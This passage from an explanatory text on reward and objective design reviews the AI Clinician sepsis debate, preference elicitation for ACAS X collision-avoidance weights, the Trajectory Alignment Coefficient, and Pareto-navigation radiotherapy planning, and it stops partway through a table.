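Researchers disagreed over whether to trust a sepsis treatment system's average score or individual cases. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues in 2018, describes a program trained on hospital records to recommend doses of both. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Its reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. On records from 128 hospitals, the estimated value of its policy was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors.

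These are estimates because the program treated no patients. The researchers used importance sampling, which scores a policy on the patients whose real treatment matched it. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in the original results that even a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the researchers' 500 trial models.

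An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Of 100 patients, 60 are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are severely ill and receive drugs, and 24 of them survive. The doctors' survival rate is 81%, or 62 on the scale from −100 to +100. Only the 60 mild cases match the no-drug policy, so its estimated survival rate is 95%, or a score of 90.

Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system and examined its recommendations for a single patient. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum, and their version advised no treatment. Its average score was still about twice that of the doctors.

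Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was one cherry-picked patient and a different model. They were right on both points. Jeter and colleagues' model used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. The patient was unusual because the doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours. One such plot can show that a system of this kind could have the fault, but not that the original had it or how common it was.

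The reply on the no-drug policy was less convincing. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that its score came from the healthiest patients, but argued that their policy could not have the same problem because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. That difference doesn't rule out a milder form of the same bias in their policy's score. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions had matched the recommendation. In the other 237, the evidence for the recommendation may be thin. They stressed that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

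Jeter and colleagues and Komorowski and colleagues disagreed partly about the objective. Jeter and colleagues wanted a reward for keeping blood pressure in range, which Komorowski and colleagues had deliberately left out because treatments that improve such short-term measures have sometimes reduced survival. Inspecting more results won't settle that disagreement, but it could help with another complaint, about the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the record may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and the program may learn to give it to such patients. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) examines this issue in a simulated trial.

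*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) better answers the charge of cherry-picking by using a stated rule to choose cases. It selects patients for whom a model recommends surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicts a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then see the predicted course next to what happened. In recent sepsis research, this exposed a bias towards predicting discharge and a tendency to recommend high vasopressor doses that may have come from small samples. The model also predicted that patients would go home while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible. As with the pilots' response time in ACAS X, that fault lies in the model's predictions, not in the reward.

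### Tables, policy plots and replays

What reviewers can learn also depends on how the cases are presented. The AI Clinician's summary figures show that it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in reality, but not whether the extra doses went to patients with low blood pressure. Agreement rates can also mislead. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that its program disagreed with doctors less about vasopressors than about fluids, partly because it could not recommend vasopressors in any state where doctors had never used them.

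A policy plot shows what the system would do across a range of situations, including many that no test case covers. In Katz and colleagues' plots of a simplified collision avoidance system, a notch marks the last seconds before a collision, where the system gives no advice because it would come too late. A table of alert rates would not show that gap, and a replay would show it only if someone picked the right encounter. But these plots are readable because the vertical logic of ACAS X has only five variables. The AI Clinician compresses 48 variables into its 750 states, so no pair of axes gives a similar overview.

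Replays show the order of events. Lee and colleagues plot each encounter from above and from the side, using colors to show the instructions and symbols to show whether the pilot is responding yet, so readers can see two aircraft cross during the response delay. For sepsis, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an interactive display of patients' courses over time, built around the AI Clinician.

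Researchers have also begun to test combinations of displays. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners choose between two reward functions for a version of the hungry and thirsty agent from the first section. Every practitioner can see an expert's ranking of example runs, with video clips. Some also see a score for how closely each reward function agrees with that ranking, and others see both the score and a plot of the differences.

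## Learning the weights from reviewers' comparisons

Reviewers who have looked at a set of results can usually say which ones they prefer, but an optimizer needs numerical weights. The ACAS X team set these weights by hand, adjusting one after another until the system behaved better. Software can do part of this work by showing a reviewer two results at a time, recording which one the reviewer prefers, and calculating the weights that best explain the choices. Inferring people's weights from their answers to questions is called preference elicitation.

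### From a choice to a weight

The calculation needs a formula for how much a reviewer values a result, known as a utility function. The usual choice is linear:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the metrics of result x, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. This is the weighted sum from the first section, except that higher is now better, so collisions and alerts have negative weights.

The calculation also needs an assumption about mistakes, because people don't always pick the result they value more. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the chance that a reviewer prefers a to b is

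P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

The chance that a reviewer prefers one result to another depends only on the difference in their utility. If the two are equally good, the chance of preferring either is 50%. The chance of preferring the better result is 73% when it leads by 1, 88% when it leads by 2 and 95% when it leads by 3. Reviewers therefore seldom get an obvious comparison wrong, but they choose almost at random when the results are close.

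Settings A, B and C of the invented warning system from the first section had 2, 3 and 6 collisions and 900, 400 and 150 alerts. Suppose each alert has a penalty of 1 and the team considers three possible penalties for a collision, 50, 150 and 600, all equally likely at first. The team also has to assume how reliable the reviewer is, so it counts a difference of 100 alerts as one unit of utility. If the collision penalty is 150, the total penalty is 850 for B and 1,050 for C. B leads by 2 units, so the reviewer should choose B over C 88% of the time.

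| Collision penalty | Probability before | Chance of choosing B over C | Probability after the reviewer chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3% | 27% | 12.5% |
| 150 | 33.3% | 88% | 41.0% |
| 600 | 33.3% | almost 100% | 46.5% |

The team calculates the last column using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the answer it received, then divides by the total so that the three add up to 100%. This answer makes a penalty of 50 unlikely, but does little to distinguish 150 from 600, because a reviewer with either penalty would probably choose B.

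### Choosing the next question

The team can now ask about A and B or about A and C. To decide, it can calculate how much each question would reduce entropy on average. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty that He and Dragan used to pick driving scenes. After the first answer, entropy is 1.42 bits. Asking about A and B would reduce it by 0.46 bits on average, asking about A and C by 0.71, and repeating the first question by 0.26.

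Comparing A and C is the better question because the reviewer's likely choice depends strongly on which of the remaining candidate penalties is correct. A reviewer with a penalty of 600 would almost certainly choose A, while one with a penalty of 150 would choose it only 18% of the time. Choosing A would therefore raise the probability of 600 to 86%, and choosing C would lower it to almost zero. We would learn less from comparing A and B, because a reviewer with a penalty of 600 would choose A only 73% of the time.

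*Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird's 2015 master's thesis at MIT, applied this selection rule to ACAS X. For every available pair of designs, his program calculates the expected entropy over the three answers it accepts (the first design, the second or no preference). It then selects the pair with the lowest expected entropy for the next question. After ten answers, checking 100 pairs took about ten seconds on a four-core processor.

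His model of the reviewer differs slightly from Bradley–Terry. It assumes that a reviewer's weights vary a little from answer to answer around an average μ, following a normal distribution. The chance of preferring x to y is then

Φ(μ · (x − y) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in utility. (The thesis prints the variance in place of σ.) The resulting curve has nearly the same shape as the Bradley–Terry one.

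### How many questions, and how many mistakes

Lepird first tested the method on simulated experts. He generated 100 random designs with three metrics each and set the expert's true weights to 5, −1 and 2. The program saw only the expert's answers, up to 50 of them, and had to recover the weights. He repeated each test 100 times and compared four methods:

- his Bayesian method, with the questions that reduced entropy most
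- the same method with random questions
- the same method, always comparing the current favorite with the design most likely to beat it
- an older method based on linear programming, with random questions

When the expert never made mistakes, the entropy questions gave the smallest error. Random questions came second and linear programming third. Comparing everything with the current favorite did worst, because a choice between two mediocre designs often reveals more about the weights.

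The fallible expert followed the Bradley–Terry model, with some "no preference" answers added. The entropy questions again did best, but linear programming was now only slightly better than guessing weights at random. Linear programming minimizes how much the weights violate the answers, so an answer changes the estimate only if it contradicts the current estimate. Most answers therefore have no effect, and contradictory answers keep the estimate from settling.

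A newer family of methods discards every set of weights inconsistent with an answer. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) proved in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* that, with well-chosen questions, the region of possible weights shrinks at a steady rate towards the true ones. The proof assumes error-free answers. A single wrong answer would permanently remove the true weights, whereas in a Bayesian method it would only lower their probability.

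Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, used a Bayesian method to model how future air taxis will land, and tested how many mistaken comparisons it can tolerate. For each question, an expert sees sample landings from two policies and picks the more realistic set. From the answers, the program learns three penalties, for acceleration, abrupt changes in acceleration, and speed near the ground. With simulated answers, it came close to the right penalties after about 40 questions, which they estimate would take an expert 15 minutes. Making 10% of the answers wrong had little effect, and 20% slowed the learning. At 30%, the program no longer approached the right penalties. They placed the errors at random, which is probably a harsher test than real answers would be, because people mostly err on close calls.

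These simulated experts all had fixed weights on the same metrics the program used. The tests therefore show that the arithmetic can recover such weights from a manageable number of answers, but they don't show whether real reviewers have weights like these.

### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons don't determine the overall scale of the weights. Making every weight ten times larger doesn't change whether a reviewer prefers A to B. Lepird therefore measured error as the angle between the estimated and the true weights, which doesn't depend on their scale, and Wei and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, larger weights have the same effect as a more reliable reviewer, since both make the choices more predictable, so the team in the example had to assume that 100 alerts make one unit.

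The scale of the weights affects the optimizer's choices only when some weights don't come from the comparisons. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer fixed the reward for landing at 10,000 and used the comparisons to set only the balance among the three penalties. The designers still had to decide how large the penalties should be relative to the landing reward.

A more serious problem arises when the list of metrics omits a quality that reviewers care about. In the first section, pilots preferred setting D to setting B because D produced no reversed alerts, even though it produced 20 more alerts overall and just as many collisions. If the program counts only collisions and alerts, D scores 0.2 units worse than B whatever the collision penalty is, so all three candidate penalties give the pilots' answer a 45% chance. Bayes' rule then leaves the penalties' probabilities unchanged, however many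 times the pilots repeat the answer.

The problem gets worse if the settings also differ in collisions. Suppose D had 4 collisions instead of 3, and the pilots still preferred it for its lack of reversals. Starting from equal odds, the program would now assign a 68% probability to the lowest collision penalty and less than 1% to the highest. It would infer that the pilots care little about collisions, when they had only objected to contradictory advice.

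If reviewers give several answers in a row that are unlikely under the model, the objective may be missing a term, but somebody still has to work out which one. In early tests of the landing model, the simulated air taxis sometimes slowed so much that they flew backwards. The researchers noticed this themselves and added a penalty for it. They list finding the right terms as one of the problems their method leaves unsolved.

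### Two trials on ACAS X

Lepird then used his method on the real ACAS X. Software was already searching for the system's internal costs, but it needed a single score to maximize, and the weights in that score came from intuition. He proposed repeatedly optimizing for a while, asking experts to compare the designs found so far, and inferring new weights from their answers.

The score was a sum over the metrics:

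u = Σ pᵢ × exp(−(mᵢ / tᵢ)²)

Here mᵢ is the value of a metric such as the alert rate, tᵢ is its target, and pᵢ is its weight. The thesis prints the exponent without the minus sign, which would make the utility rise with the number of collisions. Either the sign is missing or the formula is a cost to be minimized. With the minus sign, each metric contributes its full weight at zero, 37% of it at the target and 2% at twice the target. The weights thus apply to metrics measured against their targets, so equal weights do not mean that an alert is as bad as a collision.

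The smaller trial used two metrics, the rates of near collisions and of alerts, and varied two of the system's most important costs. The initial weights were 0.990 for near collisions and 0.010 for alerts. After 50 designs, an expert compared some of them, and the weights inferred from those comparisons were 0.508 and 0.492. The search then split into two branches of 50 designs each, one with the old weights and one with the new.

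The original weights favored safety far more heavily than they appear to. If both metrics start at their targets, a 1% rise in near collisions lowers the score by more than eliminating every alert would raise it. With the new weights, a 1% rise in one metric is offset by about a 1% fall in the other. The branch with the old weights therefore concentrated on safety and put too little emphasis on alerts, while the other branch found designs that suited the expert better. Because both branches started from the same 50 designs and had the same number of further attempts, the difference is good evidence that the comparisons changed the outcome, though it comes from only one expert and one pair of runs.

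The larger trial covered twelve metrics and eight internal costs, and the optimization took months. After several weeks with intuitive weights, Lepird's team took five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research program SESAR, potential vendors and pilot associations. These reviewers compared the designs and commented that metrics 1 and 2 were better than expected, that 3 and 4 should improve, even if 1 and 2 got worse, and that 12 needed improvement.

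The program received only the comparisons. The table gives eight of the twelve metrics, whose names Lepird withheld because the trade-offs are sensitive. The values are averages over the designs found before and after the weights changed.

| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Mean value before | Mean value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 2.567 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.566 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 2.227 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.228 × 10⁻⁶ |
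| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 |
| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | 0.4643 | 0.4274 |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | 0.1356 | 0.1479 |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The new weights match the comments. The weights on metrics 3, 4 and 12 rose, and those on 1 and 2 fell. This is a useful check because the program did not use the comments. Metrics 3, 4 and 12 then improved by about 6%, 8% and 3%, while 1 and 2 hardly changed. The program's sponsors were satisfied with the balance.

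The other rows are less consistent. The weight on metric 6 rose almost sevenfold, yet its value got slightly worse. The weight on metric 11 halved, and its value fell by 90%, possibly because of a misprint. If lower is better for every metric, as the corrected formula implies, eight of the twelve moved in the direction expected from their new weights.

Lepird warns against reading too much into the table. The second stage of the search started where the first had stopped, so the values would probably have improved even with the old weights. A proper test would have repeated the second stage without the comparisons, but the team did not have the resources to do that. He says the loop also worked well on several later occasions, but concedes that this evidence is anecdotal.

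Five designs are also too few to determine twelve weights. They form only ten pairs, and the differences between them span at most four independent directions. However many experts take part, their answers can determine at most four combinations of the twelve weights, so the intuitive starting values must have set much of the rest. The method also merged regulators, vendors and pilots into one imaginary reviewer, which treats any disagreement between them as error.

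For traffic alerts, another part of the thesis, Lepird mapped the Pareto front directly with a genetic algorithm instead of using weights. The map showed a weakness in the alerting logic, and changing the logic improved the alerts on every measure, which no reweighting could have done.

### Scoring weights against a reviewer's choices

Comparisons can also be used to check weights that somebody has chosen by hand. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced in 2025, measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's choices between trajectories, meaning recorded runs of the system. For each pair that the person has compared, software checks which run earns more reward. The coefficient is

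(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function rates as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives the example of a car that can drive safely for a reward of 10, stay parked for 0, or crash for −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The three outcomes and this policy form six pairs. The reward function matches people's preferences on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Multiplying all rewards by a positive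 number doesn't change the coefficient, which is convenient because comparisons contain no information about scale.

In the study of the hungry and thirsty agent, 11 practitioners picked the reward function that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's evaluation metric, so it was unusually reliable.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the weights, all participants could see how much reward each clip would earn. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's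 final weights and counted how often the lander touched the pad.

| | With the coefficient (6 people) | Without it (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Individual success rates | 0, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |
| Range of adjustments | 5 to 89 | 8 to 86 |

The difference in success is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). The average of 0.20 comes from a single person who succeeded almost every time. If one more person in that group had done as well, the average would have been 0.40. The ranges for the number of adjustments overlap almost completely, so the study gives no good reason to think that seeing the coefficient reduces that number. Participants who saw the coefficient did report a lighter mental workload, about 2.8 compared with 4.1 on the questionnaire's scale.

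The individual results also suggest that a high coefficient doesn't guarantee successful training. One participant's weights scored 0.62 and led to success every time, while another's scored 0.68 and never did. A third participant set every weight to zero except a reward of 1,000 for a safe landing. Those weights scored 0.73 but led to success only 17% of the time, presumably because an untrained lander rarely lands safely and so gets little reward to learn from. The coefficient measures whether a reward function ranks finished runs correctly, but the designer also needs the training procedure to find a good policy from that reward function (A and R in the notation of the first section).

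Muslimani and colleagues then used software to fit the eight weights to all 148 comparisons. Fitting them with a smoothed version of the coefficient led to a success rate of 0.70, and a standard Bradley–Terry fit led to 0.50. This difference could easily be chance. The simulation's original reward function reached 1.00. The fitted weights did about as well as those from participants who had seen the coefficient, and nobody had to make 40 or 50 adjustments to get them, though the fitting did require someone to watch 148 pairs of clips first.

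In a racing game, the two ways of fitting gave very different weights. Software ranked laps by time, and the only weight to learn was the one on progress along the track, with all others fixed. The Bradley–Terry fit produced a weight of 0.5 and the smoothed coefficient produced 7.0, and cars trained with the second weight were about seven seconds a lap faster. Some of the comparisons contradicted the progress measure. A Bradley–Terry fit accounts for contradictions by making the utility differences small, which here made the progress weight small relative to the fixed weights. The smoothed coefficient instead limits the influence of any one pair.

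### Asking questions during the search

Lepird alternated long stretches of optimization with occasional questions. Later research has combined the two more closely, mostly through Bayesian optimization. Like the ACAS X search, this method uses a statistical model of earlier results to decide which design to test next.

Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, pointed out that earlier methods estimated a reviewer's utility function once and then treated the estimate as exact. If the estimate is wrong, the search can settle on a poor design. Their method instead accounts for uncertainty in the estimate. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, used this approach in a loop that alternates between asking the reviewer for comparisons and running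 new experiments. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) steers the search towards both the Pareto front and the reviewer's preferences. It came closer to both than competing methods on six test problems, including car safety and ship design.

Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, drop the strong assumption that utility is linear. They model it as a flexible curve over the metrics, so that a reviewer can, for example, stop caring about a metric once it is good enough. Their program asks about the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. This favors promising designs, which resembles the rule that did worst in Lepird's test with a perfect expert. But Lepird wanted weights that would guide an optimizer into regions it had not yet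 explored, while Huber and colleagues want to find one good design and so have little reason to ask about bad ones.

Their method worked on problems with up to nine metrics. It took 62 to 80 answers, counting the random questions at the start, which is a lot to ask of a busy pilot or doctor. Mistakes slowed it down, but it still worked at an error rate of 30%. Huber and colleagues measured that rate on pairs from the top 1% of designs, where choices are hardest, and their simulated reviewer made fewer mistakes on easier pairs, so the rate isn't comparable to the 30% that caused failure in the air taxi study. At the end the program can also offer a short list of designs instead of one, which helped most when the reviewer had given few answers or made many mistakes.

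An expert's time also has a cost, which *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) weighs against the cost of testing. At each step, the program estimates how much a new test and a comparison question would each improve the final choice, divides each estimate by its cost, and picks the option with the higher result. When questions cost little, it finds good designs at lower total cost than testing alone. When they cost a lot or the answers are unreliable, it goes back to testing. However, the expert is asked to predict which of two designs would score higher on a utility function the program already has. An engineer may well be able to do this without being able to estimate the scores, but the answers don't show what the engineer wants.

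### When to ask for comparisons, weights or comments

Comparisons are most useful when the list of metrics is nearly complete and reviewers can recognize a better result but can't state the trade-off. Reviewers also have to be able to see how the results differ. Pilots can judge reversals from a few replays, but they could watch replays for weeks without noticing a small change in the rate of near collisions. For a metric like that, they would have to compare tables of numbers, and it may be no harder to ask them directly how many extra alerts they would accept.

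Direct weights also make sense when a rough answer is enough. If everyone's estimate of the collision penalty falls within the range that selects setting B, forty comparison questions would waste time. Intuitive weights are also a sensible starting point for a Bayesian method, provided that someone works out what they imply. If someone had asked whether a 1% rise in near collisions is worse than all the alerts put together, Lepird's first trial would probably not have used weights of 0.990 and 0.010.

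A middle way is to ask reviewers whether they would take one result for certain or a gamble between a better and a worse one. The answers show how much better one result is than another, which plain comparisons reveal only indirectly. Lepird decided against such questions because they are harder to answer and the answers are likely to be less reliable.

In the early rounds, when a term is probably missing, reviewers need to be able to describe what is wrong in their own words. No answer to "which of these is better?" could have added a penalty for flying backwards. Collecting a reason with each comparison takes little effort, and Lepird's larger trial is a good example of how to use the reasons. It used the comments to identify which metrics needed work and the comparisons to determine by how much. If a reason conflicts with the comparison, or if the reviewer mentions something that no metric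 measures, it is better to look at that pair of results again before changing any weights.

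## Letting the reviewer choose among solutions: radiotherapy planning

The ACAS X developers could spend months on one cost function because every aircraft would use it. Radiotherapy departments set up a new objective for almost every patient, usually within hours, because each tumor's position among the organs is different. In many departments, physicians no longer have to guess at the weights, because software computes a range of good treatment plans and someone picks one.

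### One plan and two revisions

In external beam radiotherapy, a machine aims beams from several angles so that they overlap in the tumor. Each beam also passes through healthy tissue. Since the mid-1990s, machines have been able to vary the intensity across a beam by sliding leaves in and out of its path, a technique known as intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT). Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, describes the calculation. Software divides the beams into about 10,000 small squares and the patient's scan into about a million cubes, called voxels. The dose depends linearly on the beam intensities:

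d = Dx

Here x lists the intensity of each square, d lists the dose in each voxel, and D contains the dose that each square adds to each voxel. The optimizer looks for the intensities that minimize a weighted sum of penalties:

f(d) = w₁f₁(d) + w₂f₂(d) + … + wₙfₙ(d)

A typical penalty for an organ is the sum, over its voxels, of the squared dose above some threshold. The tumor's penalty is the sum of squared departures from the prescribed dose.

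A physician prescribes the tumor dose and the limits for nearby organs. A planner, usually a dosimetrist or medical physicist, translates these into thresholds and weights, then runs the optimizer. The physician inspects the resulting dose on the scan and on a dose-volume histogram, a curve showing how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. If the physician objects, the planner changes the weights or thresholds and reruns the optimizer. According to Craft, this repeats until the plan is satisfactory or time runs out.

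Here is an illustrative case, with invented numbers and only two beams. A prostate tumor needs 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose). The planner sets thresholds of 20 Gy for the rectum and 22 Gy for the bladder. One beam passes through the rectum and the other through the bladder, and each gives its organ as much dose as it adds to the tumor. If both organs stayed at their thresholds, the tumor would get only 42 Gy, so the three goals conflict by 18 Gy. The objective is

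f = w_T × (60 − tumor dose)² + w_R × (rectum dose − 20)² + w_B × (bladder dose − 22)²

where the organ terms count only above the thresholds. At the minimum, the weight multiplied by the amount of the miss is the same for all three goals. With weights of 4, 1 and 1, the tumor gets 2 Gy too little and each organ 8 Gy too much.

| Plan | Weights (tumor, rectum, bladder) | Tumor dose | Rectum dose | Bladder dose |
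|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 58.0 Gy | 28.0 Gy | 30.0 Gy |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 57.4 Gy | 25.1 Gy | 32.3 Gy |
| 3 | 8, 2, 1 | 58.6 Gy | 25.5 Gy | 33.1 Gy |

The physician sends back plan 1 because the rectum dose is too high, and the planner doubles the rectum weight. That lowers the rectum dose by 2.9 Gy but also lowers the tumor dose, and the physician objects to that. The planner doubles the tumor weight, and the physician approves plan 3. The bladder now receives 3.1 Gy more than in plan 1, an increase that nobody chose and that fell on the bladder because nobody had complained about its dose.

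### Why weights are hard to work with

A rectum weight of 2 multiplies a sum of squared doses. It has no clinical meaning, so a physician has no reason to have an opinion about it. Physicians would rather reason about the chance of curing the tumor and the chance of each complication. Craft explains that planners rarely optimize these probabilities because there are too few data to estimate them. Even with good estimates, somebody would have to decide how much risk of harm to accept for a better chance of cure, and patients differ on that.

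Equal changes in a weight also have unequal effects. In the example, with the other weights as in plan 1, raising the rectum weight from 1 to 2 lowers the rectum dose by 2.9 Gy, from 2 to 3 by 1.4 Gy, and from 9 to 10 by only 0.1 Gy. In a patient whose goals conflict by 9 Gy instead of 18, each step would lower the dose by half as much, so a planner can't assume that a weight will have the same effect from one patient to the next. Real plans have many more terms, and Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment*, warn that a subtle change in one setting can have profound effects on the whole dose distribution.

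Even weights that work well can look arbitrary. *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution* (Wheeler, West and colleagues, 2024) lists the final settings of an automated planner for prostate cancer. For one hospital, the weight on the volume of rectum receiving at least 51.8 Gy is 29.9, and the weight on the volume receiving at least 39.6 Gy is 0.044. It is hard to believe that anyone considers the first goal about 680 times as important as the second. For another hospital, the team deleted the second goal to simplify the settings.

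Because the tool is so awkward, results depend on who uses it. *Initial evaluation of automated treatment planning software* describes an experiment in which Nelms and colleagues gave different institutions the same scan, with the tumor and organs already outlined, and the same formula for scoring the plan. The scores still varied substantially. Neither the planning software nor the delivery technique explained the differences, which Nelms and colleagues attributed to planning skill. In the notation of the first section, every institution had F in writing, but some were better than others at finding an R. In *Robustness assessment of radiotherapy treatment plans in Switzerland* (2025), Loebner, Bertholet and colleagues also found substantial variation in dose between Swiss institutions planning the same three cases.

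Better software narrows the gap between experienced and inexperienced planners. In *A study on inter-planner plan quality variability*, Lee, Wieczorek and colleagues had a senior planner, a junior planner and a novice plan treatments for single brain lesions. The senior planner's manual plans were better than the ones the clinic had used, the junior's were about as good and the novice's were worse. With an optimizer, all three produced plans that matched or beat the clinic's, although experience still had a small effect on the settings they chose.

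### Replacing weights with sliders

Multicriteria optimization (MCO) covers methods that handle conflicting goals without reducing them to one set of weights. Goal programming looks for a plan that meets every target on a list, but it doesn't reward improving on a target once the plan meets it. Prioritized optimization works down a ranked list of goals. In Craft's example, the spinal cord may receive no more than 45 Gy, and the first step maximizes the chance of controlling the tumor, reaching 98%. The second step minimizes the lung dose while keeping that chance at 97% or more.

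Both methods produce a single plan, whereas Pareto navigation computes a set of plans on the Pareto front and lets a person move among them. The planner first chooses the objectives and the limits that no plan may break. The software then optimizes many combinations of the objectives. In *Advantages and limitations of navigation-based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025) tested one commercial system on throat cancer. The system computes 3N + 1 plans for N objectives, so 15 objectives require 46 plans.

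Each objective then gets a slider. Dose is linear in the beam intensities, so averaging the intensities of two plans averages their doses, and the software can show the effect of moving a slider immediately, without optimizing again. Halfway between plans 1 and 3 in the example, the tumor gets 58.3 Gy, the rectum 26.8 Gy and the bladder 31.5 Gy. A physician who pulled the rectum slider down would have seen the bladder dose go up and could have stopped there. The physician can also lock a slider, for instance at a safe dose for the spinal cord, which shortens the range of the others.

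Averaging works only if a mixture of two good plans is also good. Craft thinks this usually holds for doses. It fails for hardware limits, because the average of two five-beam plans may need ten beams. The software therefore has to convert the chosen plan into one the machine can deliver, which shifts the dose slightly. In Howard and colleagues' ten patients, mean doses changed by up to 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by up to 1.8 Gy. In one patient, the change put the spinal canal over its dose limit and required a new plan.

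A more worrying result came from running the optimizer ten times for the same patient with identical settings. In seven runs, the sliders showed that a dose limit for the upper swallowing muscles was attainable, and in the other three they showed that it wasn't. Howard and colleagues suspect that the optimizer's random element caused the difference. A main attraction of sliders is that they show what is possible, so one unlucky run may lead a physician to give up on an attainable goal.

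### Do physicians prefer the plans they can choose?

Craft (2010), in *New Directions and Clinical Applications of Multicriteria Optimization*, reported the first clinical comparison of multicriteria optimization (MCO) with standard planning, in five patients with brain tumors and five with pancreatic cancer. Planners prepared each treatment with the clinic's usual software, without special instructions, and logged their time. Each patient also got an MCO plan with seven evenly spaced beams and a standard template of objectives, and a physician moved the sliders. MCO planning took about 15 minutes, compared with two to three hours for standard planning. The MCO doses were almost always preferred, and in the remaining cases were considered neither better nor worse.

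The difference in time is too large to be due to chance. The preference is weaker evidence, because the two methods used different vendors' software and a physician had steered only one set of plans. Later studies also found time savings. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* compared plans for stomach cancer and reported a median active planning time of 37 minutes with MCO and 91 minutes without.

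Kierkels and colleagues gave MCO a harder test by comparing plans that three novices made using sliders with those of planners with at least five years' experience. Two oncologists rated the plans for 20 patients with head and neck cancer without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, general quality averaged 3.6 for the novices and 3.8 for the experienced planners, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The oncologists preferred the experienced planners' version in 60% of the side-by-side comparisons. But the novices averaged 43 minutes per plan, compared with about 205 for the conventional method.

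The novices' plans also reduced the mean dose to the salivary gland on the side away from the tumor from 28.1 to 23.0 Gy, which lowered the predicted risk of dry mouth from 27% to 19%. The predicted risk of swallowing problems did not fall, and Kierkels and colleagues had expected this because their template had no objectives for the swallowing muscles. Howard and colleagues gave those muscles their own sliders and cut the mean dose by 2.0 Gy in the upper and middle muscles and 3.4 Gy in the lower ones. A reviewer can't choose a trade-off that the list of objectives leaves out, just as reweighting couldn't make the warning system in the first section count reversals.

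All these comparisons changed the method. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (2017), Müller, Shih and colleagues instead kept MCO and changed who used it. Dosimetrists had already prepared MCO plans for 12 brain tumor patients and 10 prostate patients. The treating physicians then moved the sliders themselves, without seeing the earlier plans. Two weeks later, they made a blind comparison of each patient's two plans. A second physician, who had done none of the planning, also judged the prostate cases.

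| Cases and reviewer | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, planning physician | 3 | 6 | 3 |
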